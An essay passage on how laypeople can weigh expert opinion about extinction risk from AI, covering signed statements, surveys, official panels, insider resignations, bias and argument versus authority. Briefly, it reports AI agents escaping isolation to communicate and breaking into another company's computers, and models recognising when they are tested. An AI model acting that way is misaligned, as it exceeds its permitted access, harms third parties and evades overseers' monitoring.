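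### What a signature attests

The AI Impacts researchers chose whom to invite to their survey without knowing how those people would answer. Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, and its organisers do not list those who refused.

A long list of experts who hold a view does not show how common that view is among experts. In 2001 the Discovery Institute, an American organisation that promotes intelligent design, began to publish a list of scientists who doubted that Darwin's theory could explain the complexity of life. The list eventually had more than a thousand names. A group that defends the teaching of evolution replied with a statement in support of the theory that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, could sign. More than a thousand did. Only about one American in a hundred has such a name, so scientists who accept evolution must vastly outnumber those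 who doubt it.

Nobody has published a comparable list for the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories did not commit themselves to any probability, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 99 per cent could both sign. Two people who agree on the probability could also disagree about signing, because priorities depend partly on values. *What do experts know* warns that expert opinion often contains values from outside the expert's domain, and knowing a lot about neural networks does not make a signatory's values more authoritative.

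Newspapers simplified the message. Dorsey (2023) recalls in *Are AI Experts Worried About Its Threat to Humanity?* that virtually every major news outlet ran a headline about experts who worried that AI could cause extinction. The signatures support that headline if "experts" means some experts, but they don't show what most AI researchers believe. They also refute the claim that no serious AI researcher believes in the danger, since a handful of well-known names is enough to do that.

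Even apart from the financial interests of those who run AI companies, the several hundred signatories are not independent of one another. They had read many of the same books and papers, and later signatories could see who had already signed. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a cancer specialist who has not seen a patient's test results and tells him he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague told her so. Lackey accepts that the specialist knows the diagnosis, but thinks she should not assert it as an expert, because she could not answer the patient's questions. A signatory who relies entirely on Hinton is in the same position, and a reader cannot tell from the list which signatories do.

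Groups of researchers continued to publish joint texts in 2026, among them *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy published a working paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Co-authors usually examine an argument more closely than people who sign a single sentence, and they can correct one another's mistakes before they publish, so the result deserves more trust than a first draft by one of them. But their agreement is not further evidence, since they wrote the text together. The working paper's title is also a question about what would follow from an explosion, so an author could think one unlikely and still want governments to prepare.

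Papers can depend on one another as well. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites this working paper, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 essay introducing the idea of an intelligence explosion, and a November 2026 forecast of one in 2027. Before counting these as three sources, a reader has to check how much the later authors worked out for themselves, because a list of references does not show it.

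Surveys are a better guide to how many AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion, but the answer again depends on the question, so people can quote different results as the opinion of the field. AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median respondent in 2023 gave only a 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines being able to do every task.

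### Official panels

Governments have set up panels to report on what experts think. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. They nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide on the text. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

The report describes disagreement in prose. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, others considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. That is a fair description of the range of opinion, but the edition did not give the number of experts behind each view, so a reader could not tell whether a view belonged to half the field or to a few people.

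The United Nations uses a more political procedure. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The rules call for a balance of regions and of men and women, and allow no more than two members from any one country or institution. These rules do not select for knowledge of AI, but they make it less likely that all the members learned what they know from the same few people. Agreement among them should therefore be stronger evidence than agreement among 40 people from one laboratory.

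Neither body needs to force its members to agree. A panel could publish each member's probability and reasons, without names if necessary, much as Delphi researchers publish the spread of their participants' ratings. Readers could then see how many members dissented and what the dissenters would have to be wrong about for the majority to be right.

Readers also need to avoid counting the same person more than once. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) includes Bengio and notes that he signed the 2023 statement and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Someone who cites the article, the statement and the report has cited Bengio three times, although many other people signed the statement and contributed to the report.

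### What a deep split shows

If a fair count shows that experts are deeply divided, there may be no experts at all. Lackey sets out the argument, which assumes that expertise requires knowledge. If two people who are equally likely to be right disagree, the argument goes, neither has a good reason to prefer their own view. Keeping it would then be irrational, and an irrational belief is not knowledge. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued along these lines that controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge.

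Lackey describes two ways to resist this conclusion. First, people who disagree about primary questions often agree about secondary ones. Opponents in the abortion debate, for example, largely agree on which issues matter. Second, an expert might only need to say true things reliably, without knowing them. A creationist teacher, for example, might teach evolution accurately without believing it. On this view, if one side in the dispute about superhuman AI is reliably right, it contains experts, no matter how many people disagree.

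Lackey thinks that disagreement also threatens our ability to identify experts, even if they exist. People who disagree about one question tend to disagree about the surrounding questions too, including who the experts are, so an outsider has no undisputed way to identify them. She proposes treating experts as advisers instead of authorities. Listeners who are supposed to let an authority's word replace their own reasons have no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other. But they can weigh what advisers say as evidence, as jurors weigh the testimony of the experts for each side. Lackey adds that people can often tell who explains things clearly and listens to their concerns, even when they cannot tell who is right.

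This is a sensible way to use experts, but it is less useful for identifying them, because a patient and open-minded phrenologist could also explain his subject well. Lackey agrees that an adviser must be reliable as well, and nobody can yet check who is reliable about superhuman AI.

Some people who fear superhuman AI find the disagreement among experts alarming in itself. AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from nearly zero to 99 per cent, and to these critics that range shows that nobody understands what companies are trying to build. Nuclear physicists, they argue, do not disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand reactors. The critics also argue that most people would want a new invention kept off the market if one expert said that it would kill everyone and another said that it probably wouldn't, so the burden of proof should fall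 on the builders.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and a listener trusts them equally. The average is about 10 per cent. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives a chance of about 1.6 per cent. The results differ by a factor of about six, but few people would board a plane with either chance of crashing. To reach a negligible figure by averaging, the listener would have to be almost certain that the more worried expert is wrong, and the experts' disagreement alone gives no reason to think so.

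The objection is that experts would be just as divided if none of them knew anything. People guessing what is in a sealed box will give different answers whether it holds a bomb or something harmless. If experts are also guessing, they are about as likely to disagree if superhuman AI is safe as if it is deadly. Their disagreement then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not make a listener more worried. The calculation also assumed that both experts' figures were worth averaging, which they are not if both are guesses.

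The objection works against anyone who treats the split as evidence of danger. But the split is not reassuring either, because the prediction that superhuman AI will be safe is also a guess.

A few experts' worries do not always justify stopping, either. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some critics claimed that it might create black holes that would destroy the Earth. The physicists could answer that cosmic rays had struck the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Anyone could examine that reply without counting how many physicists accepted it, but nobody has made a comparable observation about superhuman AI.

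The experts also do not divide neatly into two camps. In the 2023 survey, 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues infer that there is no strong evidence, understood by all the experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. Hinton's position is similar. According to International Business Times, he told the BBC in 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, and that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

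## Insiders, interests and excluded critics

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, replied with his own estimate of the risk of extinction. The BBC asked Hinton about that estimate the next day, and he said that a 10 per cent risk was not unreasonable. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Few of them could judge his claims about AI, so they had to decide how much it mattered that he had worked for the companies that build it.

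### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge quantity of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quotes posts in which he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said he had heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press.

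He was more careful in some interviews. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. But he also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

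Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believe. His own estimate of more than 10 per cent covers the decade to 2036, which ends several years after Coxon's date. When Hinton, on *Newsnight*, declined to call that figure too high, the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Hubinger had confirmed only a statement about his colleagues' beliefs, and neither he nor Hinton had offered new evidence about superhuman AI. Viewers could still easily have come away thinking that three experts had confirmed one another.

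Some headlines suggested that Coxon had witnessed something. The Information's was *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. According to Fortune's, he quit in alarm at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had been at Anthropic for only four months. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) called him a whistleblower, a word Coxon rejects. He told Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers say in private.

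Coxon also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the company would do as the pressure to win increased. Senator Sanders nevertheless wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future. The word "admit" implies that the danger is real and that the builders know it, whereas Coxon and Hubinger had said that they believed it.

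### What an insider can know

People inside a laboratory know things that outsiders don't. A pretraining researcher can see how well the next model performs months before the public can try it, and some models may never be released. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* mentions OpenAI's announcement in September that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. OpenAI's staff have experience using that model that outside critics lack.

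Insiders also know how their colleagues work, for example whether anyone skips a safety test to meet a deadline. Coxon said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. Other researchers can confirm or deny this claim about existing systems.

Coxon is also a reasonable witness to what his colleagues believe, though one employee hears only a small part of what a company's staff think, and people are more likely to confide their fears to someone who shares them. He told *Wired* that he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" at Anthropic, and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be decisive. But he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with his broader claim about "the people building AI". An anonymous survey of both companies' staff would be better evidence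 than his impression.

Insiders' early access does not show them how superhuman AI would behave, because no laboratory has such a system to study. It puts them perhaps several months ahead of outsiders, and only in knowing how fast AI is improving.

People who work at a laboratory may not know what even its existing systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way to communicate with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI then gave METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, limited access to investigate. Outsiders can therefore see some of what insiders see if a company allows it, without relying on the word of someone who has quit.

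Coxon says he was withholding no secrets from the public beyond what his colleagues were already discussing among themselves. This counts against any suspicion a listener might have that he left because he had seen something frightening he could not reveal. Newport offers a different explanation for why people like Coxon are alarmed.

### Newport's explanation and Singal's reply

In a *New York Times* column that the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) also published, Newport traces the alarm to the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings in the 2000s. Its members tried to train themselves to think more clearly, and many came to regard uncontrolled superhuman AI as the gravest threat to humanity.

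Newport then shows how close the community was to the companies. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it did not take alignment seriously enough. Newport accepts that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably not call themselves rationalists today, but he thinks they absorbed the assumption that AI must transform everything. He therefore reads their ominous language as "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I.", not as a sign that they have discovered something terrible.

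This is a good argument against inferring secret evidence from public alarm. If people from this background would sound alarmed whether or not their laboratories had found anything, their alarm has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower. Coxon comes from this background, having spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists.

But the argument fits some people better than others. Hinton and Bengio spent decades working on neural networks before they became known for warning about superhuman AI. A shared background also explains a steady belief better than it explains a change of mind. Coxon's friends had not thought him especially likely to leave his job for ethical reasons, so something probably changed his mind, though that may have been the race between the companies rather than a technical discovery.

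The argument also cannot show that the alarm is mistaken, because the rationalists might have been right from the start. An insider who learned to worry from them would then be right too.

Newport tries to test his explanation on people without ties to the community. He points out that China treats AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell, and that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses science-fiction fears as unhelpful. Singal finds it baffling that anyone would defer to the Chinese Communist Party on this question, and "extremely silly" to treat Huang as unbiased. His objection is sound, because China's government and Huang differ from Amodei in what they stand to gain as well as in what they have read, and the comparison cannot show which difference explains their views.

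Singal mainly objects to what he calls the Weirdo Argument. He agrees that many people who worry about AI are odd, and mentions polyamory and sex parties, but says this shouldn't serve "as a shortcut for discounting their claims". He also tells readers that he donates to effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the rationalists, and knows some of the people involved, so he may be biased.

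Singal is right that the rationalists' oddness is irrelevant. Newport's column mentions polyamory and psychedelics, which have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superhuman AI. But the best part of Newport's argument depends on how predictable the rationalists' alarm is, and it would work just as well if they lived conventional lives. Singal quotes that part without answering it.

In a follow-up essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport makes Singal's complaint more forcefully, concluding that the Anthropic employees who spoke out are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably". He gives a better reason for distrusting the companies when he charges that OpenAI ran reckless experiments before the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators can check that charge against the records of what OpenAI did. One reader replied that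 companies have to test agents that work for long periods without supervision, because competitors and criminals will use them anyway. That argument is about what responsible testing requires, which doesn't depend on how OpenAI's staff live.

Newport also claims in the essay that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He writes that we have no idea how to build such machines or whether they are even possible, and that if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations away". But someone who doesn't know how to build a machine is in a poor position to say how many innovations it still requires. The history of the rationalists doesn't support his claim, because at most it removes one reason for believing their warnings.

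### Interests and the drug studies

Newport thinks the insiders are sincere, while Huang has suggested that they are selling something. Two days after Coxon resigned, Huang asked at a Goldman Sachs conference, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Townhall, *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'*, 2026). Someone who talks about extinction to attract customers has little reason to do so in private, so Coxon's report of private fear, if accurate, favours Newport's explanation over Huang's.

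Goldman's list of five kinds of evidence includes experts' interests. He thinks a layperson may trust one expert over another if there is excellent evidence that the second is biased, no evidence that the first is, and no other basis for choosing. He allows that biased experts may be sincere. For example, an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire has a financial reason to give strong testimony in each trial, and this can distort even an honest witness's judgement.

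Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found that 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures don't prove that company funding biased anyone's judgement, because companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well.

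Suppose, though, that both groups studied equally good drugs, that the nonprofit researchers always reached the right conclusion, and that company researchers never criticised a good drug. Out of every 100 drugs, 38 would then deserve an unfavourable report, but company researchers would give one to only 5. The 95 they did not criticise would include all 62 good ones. A listener who learns that a company-sponsored study did not criticise a drug should raise the estimated chance that it is good from 62 per cent to 62/95, or about 65 per cent. The report is almost worthless as evidence, although it is more likely to be right than wrong. An unfavourable report from the same company would show conclusively that the drug was bad.

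A drug company's interest points in one direction. In the dispute about extinction, most groups have some reason to exaggerate the danger and some reason to minimise it:

| Speaker | Reason to play up extinction | Reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | A dangerous product sounds powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more | Fear may lead to a ban or put off customers |
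| Chip makers | Governments afraid of falling behind may buy more chips | A pause in AI development would reduce sales |
| Safety organisations | Donors give more when the danger seems great | Some need the laboratories' cooperation to test models |
| Academic critics | Public fear may bring money for research on AI in general | Talk of extinction may draw attention from the harms they study |
| Authors | Frightening books sell | So do books that call the fear a delusion |

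Huang's case shows how hard it can be to work out which reason is stronger. His customers include the companies he accuses. If fear sold AI, it would also help sell the chips that AI runs on, and he would hurt his own sales by objecting to it. More plausibly, he expects fear to lead to restrictions. But then the laboratories have a similar reason to avoid causing fear, which weakens his accusation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it is not obvious that investors want to hear that the product may kill them.

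The same test applies to the industry's critics and to those who fear its products. Newport notes that Yudkowsky's institute attracted many millions of dollars in donations, and the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares became a bestseller. Newport reports in *In Defense of Thinking* that his own book *Deep Work* has sold more than two million copies. His readers expect him to be sceptical of fashionable technology. Bender co-wrote *The AI Con*, whose title would be awkward to defend if the industry's boldest claims came true.

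A listener who applies the test evenly may still find that some speakers have more at stake than others. A pause in AI development could cost Nvidia much of its business, while Newport would keep his professorship and book royalties. But Goldman's conditions require one side to be free of any known bias, and none of these groups is. A listener can therefore use bias to discount some speakers more than others, but rarely to settle the question.

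Bias can also affect a whole field. Goldman describes researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they compete with neighbouring fields for money. Laypeople find this hard to detect because every expert they consult in the field may do the same. The same bias could arise as easily among AI safety researchers as among the social scientists who study the industry.

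### Speaking against one's interest

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares. He left after four. He could have waited two more months, received some shares and issued the same warning, which makes it hard to believe he was trying to raise the company's value.

Lawyers have long treated the harm a statement could do to its speaker as evidence that the speaker believed it. American courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said outside court. One exception applies when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their own finances or liberty that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

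The exception concerns what the speaker believed, and so does Coxon's sacrifice, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. His sincerity strongly supports his report of what colleagues told him, because he was there to hear it and the main worry is that he might have invented or embellished it. It gives very little support to the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone, since people have given up far more than shares for false beliefs.

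He may also have benefited. He had almost no online presence, but within a week he became one of the best-known figures in AI safety and won the approval of a community he already belonged to. This is a weak objection, since he says the response surprised him, but a person who gives up one benefit can still have other interests.

Coxon's most credible statement may be that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He had just publicly accused the company of acting irresponsibly, and this concession made his accusation less dramatic. Someone willing to invent evidence would probably have started by claiming to have seen such a compromise.

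Hubinger's reply contained a similar concession. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) included this admission in its summary of the story, while Ball and the *Newsnight* presenter concentrated on the 10 per cent. The admission is better evidence than the 10 per cent figure because Hubinger, as the head of alignment science, is in an excellent position to know whether his company has such a plan, and he still worked there when he said that it did not. Candour may suit a company that presents itself as the responsible one, so the admission was perhaps less damaging than it looks. Even so, a reader can accept it without believing that Hubinger has any special ability to estimate the chance of extinction.

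### Who gets to be an expert

Ball complains in Prospect that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. In his view, its leaders have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people cannot understand, and politicians and journalists have few resources for criticising it. He argues that the answer to Coxon and Hubinger is to reject this framing rather than dispute their probabilities. Bender, whom he quotes, wants "many different kinds of expertise to counter the power being amassed by tech companies".

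Ball gives some good examples of what journalists miss. Hinton suspects that existing AI systems are conscious, but Ball reports that very few cognitive scientists agree. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, thinks people may see consciousness in chatbots because they associate it with language. Unlike Hinton, Seth has spent his career on the relevant evidence. Likewise, an economist is better placed than a pretraining researcher to say what AI will do to employment. An interviewer who puts such questions only to people from the industry leaves out the experts in the relevant field.

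Ball's complaint is weaker on the risk of extinction. He shows that the people building AI do not "surely" know best, but linguists and cognitive scientists cannot demonstrate expertise in superhuman AI either. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, warning against regulations built around "a future fantasy". The word "fantasy" assumes an answer to the question in dispute. If Hubinger's estimate were anywhere near correct, regulators would have to take the danger seriously, however badly journalists had framed it.

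Researchers could check Bender's description of the news coverage by tallying whom journalists interviewed after Coxon's resignation and what they asked. Newport's column in the *New York Times* shows that editors did not shut critics out entirely. It does not refute Bender, because an editor can publish a critic and still keep him in what Ball calls the "sceptics box".

This is a dispute over boundary work, like the one Kaplan and Radin saw between Drexler and Smalley. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who introduced the term in 1983, argued that scientists often draw such boundaries to win authority or money, or to keep others from interfering. In one of his examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observable facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.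 Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose between them according to the competitor he faced.

AI executives also sometimes present themselves as the people who understand the technology when they ask for trust or investment. Yet Newport observes that when their own products cause trouble, they react like onlookers watching a force of nature. Their critics, too, describe relevant expertise in ways that would include themselves. Bender, a linguist, calls for many kinds of expertise. Newport, a professor of computer science, wrote in his earlier essay that people "with engineering experience" can make reasonable predictions.

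People can recognise boundary work without knowing whether the boundary is in the right place. Gieryn also described how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept phrenologists out of respectable science. The anatomists were right about phrenology, even though they had positions to protect, much as Smalley had research funding to worry about.

People can also mistake an argument for boundary work. When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling, he joked that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took this to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. A safety researcher replied under the essay that Yudkowsky meant people who have only recently heard of AI and assume that if language models stall, no other method could reach superintelligence. On that reading, Yudkowsky's point was that AI researchers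 have already abandoned several methods for better ones, and Newport could have answered it even if he disliked the joke.

### When an accusation of bias is evidence

An accusation of bias matters to the extent that a claim depends on the speaker's word. Huang called the prediction of humanity's end "complete nonsense". Those words contain no argument, so anyone who believes him because he runs Nvidia should also consider what Nvidia has to lose. Coxon's reports of private conversations also depend on his word, so it is fair to ask who supported him.

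Townhall calls Coxon's motives questionable. It reports that he had received scholarships from nonprofits funded by "anti-AI philanthropists", and that his resignation coincided with an exclusive newspaper story and immediate promotion by such groups. Coxon says that he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Someone who gets help with publicity can still be honest, but the scholarships would be a reason to look for confirmation of what he said about his colleagues. Hubinger had already provided some, publicly and under his own name.

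The accusation does not weaken a claim that listeners can assess for themselves. Coxon told Axios that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Anyone can compare that claim with what happens in other industries, and its merit would be the same even if a safety organisation had paid for his entire education.

Critics also need to apply their test to the people they agree with. Townhall examines Coxon's funding, then describes Huang as perhaps one of the world's leading experts on AI and "known for a level head", without mentioning his interest in selling chips. It also describes AI as a complex series of "if, then" trees. That is wrong about language models, which are neural networks that learn numerical settings from data, and this mistake is a better reason than Townhall's politics to distrust its account of AI.

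Some accusations of bias would apply whatever the speaker did. If employees warn about AI only to advertise it, and former employees warn only because activists have recruited them, no insider's warning could count. People who fear AI can likewise dismiss any insider's reassurance by saying that calm employees are protecting their shares and calm former employees hope to be rehired. An accusation of bias is useful only if the accuser says what an unbiased person in the same position would have done differently.

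A critic can object to a person's conduct and still answer that person's arguments. Alexander thought Pinker's public writing about AI was "dishonorable" and told him so in a letter. But he first answered Pinker's four arguments against superintelligence in order, and only then turned to "directly impugning your honor", so a reader can follow the replies without reading the personal criticism.

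## Judging a claim one part at a time

If readers can weigh Alexander's replies to Pinker separately from his personal criticism, perhaps they can also ignore who Alexander and Pinker are. Yudkowsky defended a similar idea in his December 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If ordinary readers could judge arguments this way, they would have little need to assess anyone's standing.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

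Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, sensibly believes the geologist and doubts the teenager. Then both present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur looks up the references and finds nothing wrong. If he understands the material, he should now find the two statements almost equally plausible. But if Arthur starts with a strong argument and a weak one, then learns that the people who made them have the same credentials, the strong argument remains more plausible.

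Yudkowsky explains the difference with conditional probability. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time the sprinkler is on and never when it is off. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent, while someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent. Learning that it is also night should not change the second estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, a relationship statisticians describe by saying that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

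Truth, arguments and expert opinion form a similar chain, in Yudkowsky's account. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a listener who already has the arguments does not need the sign:

P(claim | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Yudkowsky admits that nobody can rely completely on judging a claim one part at a time. A good authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and judging one step of an argument may take intuitions from thirty years of work. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself if they both made the same claim about probability theory. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to settle that question.

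For a layperson the exception is much larger. Suppose an argument works only if five independent premises are all true. A careful author gets each premise right 95 per cent of the time, and an unknown author 70 per cent of the time. The chance that the argument works then depends on how many premises the listener has checked and found true:

| Premises still unchecked | Careful author | Unknown author |
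|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 17% |
| 2 | 90% | 49% |
| 1 | 95% | 70% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The author's standing matters until the reader has checked every premise and can tell that the conclusion follows and that the author has not left out a decisive objection. Drexler's calculation of how far heat moves an assembler's tip comes close to the bottom row, because anyone with a calculator can repeat it. Most readers can't check whether a molecule will detach from the tip, so they still need to know which chemists to trust on that question.

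### Judging the debate instead of the evidence

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener infers from how two people argue that one of them has more expertise and is therefore probably right.

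Novices rarely have direct justification, because they usually lack some of the expert's premises, cannot judge how well the premises support the conclusion, and do not know the objections and the replies to them. Hardwig concludes that their trust must be blind. Goldman answers that a novice can have reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons without knowing what those reasons are.

For the indirect kind, Goldman relies mainly on whether one expert answers the other's points and gets no answers to their own. Practised debaters can partly fake this. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide in settings such as court, where people pay well for it.

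Drexler and Smalley's exchange shows that even unanswered points can mislead. Someone counting rebuttals would credit Smalley for his objection about the short list, which went unanswered only because he had the last word. They would also credit him for his reply about enzymes, which rested on a misreading. Goldman's sign is more useful when both sides have had the same chance to reply and the listener has checked that each reply addresses what the other side said. Checking this takes some understanding of the subject, but less than deciding who is right.

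### Distrusting a convincing argument

A reader who follows every step of an argument may still be wrong to believe it. Alexander first published *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* in 2013, after a friend complained that people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander decided that it would be terrible if most people had this skill.

When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about catastrophes in the solar system. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he felt stupid for having believed him. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and believed Velikovsky again. He stopped changing his mind only after he read other crackpots. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another,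 so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to believe the professors of archaeology.

Alexander justifies this in Bayesian terms. If false theories in some field convince him as often as true ones do, finding a theory convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the opinion he started with. He applies this policy mostly to fields that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments. He is glad that some people never adopt it. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

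The way he discovered his own gullibility also works for claims about superhuman AI. Someone can read the best case for each of several incompatible views, such as Yudkowsky's, Pinker's and Newport's. If each one convinces them until they read the next, feeling convinced is weak evidence that a view is right.

His solution works less well for superhuman AI. In ancient history he could rely on archaeologists, who have dug up evidence and tested their methods on it. There is no tested knowledge of superhuman AI, so a reader who ignores all the arguments keeps whatever opinion they had before. One reader will go on believing that AI is about to kill everyone, another that the idea is absurd, and both will have applied his solution correctly. Most people will judge an idea by whether it sounds weird, but a program that writes working software from a sentence of English also sounded weird until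 recently.

### Whether choosing an expert takes expertise

Levy (2024) goes further than Alexander. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a paper in the philosophy journal Erkenntnis, he thinks novices cannot reliably judge the experts either. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and that these are the right ones, but argues that only an expert can apply them well in a lasting dispute.

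He takes Goldman's criteria in turn. On arguments, he expects well-prepared debaters to always outshine genuine experts who are not skilled debaters themselves. On agreement, he points out that scientists constantly and properly depend on one another. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. How much dependence is healthy differs from field to field, so only someone who knows the field can say whether its consensus is real or groupthink. On credentials, he observes that climate sceptics could cite Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. On track records, he mentions that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, so novices have little hope of judging the predictions economists made about it.

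Levy therefore thinks a novice who judges between experts is committing a version of epistemic trespassing. In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, also trusts its graduates. Someone who trusts an unreliable television channel extends that trust just as carefully but ends up with false beliefs. Levy advises people to "trust well", though he admits this advice may not be very useful. He would rather societies made the visible signs of expertise match actual expertise, much as trade associations once helped people buy safely from strangers.

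Much of this applies to disputes about AI. To count the separate opinions in a list of worried researchers, a reader needs to know who taught whom and who examined the arguments independently. Newport and Singal both follow the subject closely but disagree about how much the rationalists' influence explains.

But other judgements in these disputes required no expertise in AI. Anyone could see that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat, or that a prize for work on neural networks did not reward predictions about what superhuman AI would do. Levy could accept such checks because they remove bad reasons for trusting someone without identifying the right expert.

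Levy also says that if a track record were easy to judge, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. This is too strong for a subject that changes quickly. Alexander and Pinker disagreed in 2022 about whether larger language models could count trophies, and within about a year anyone could check.

The advice to trust well is also harder to follow for superhuman AI than for climate science. Someone who trusts the national academies on climate will end up believing people who know the subject. Someone who trusts a university, then its computer scientists, and then what those scientists say about human extinction has trusted them further than anyone has tested. Trusting well may therefore be impossible for a claim about superhuman AI as a whole, but it is often possible for parts of the claim.

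### Four questions about one scenario

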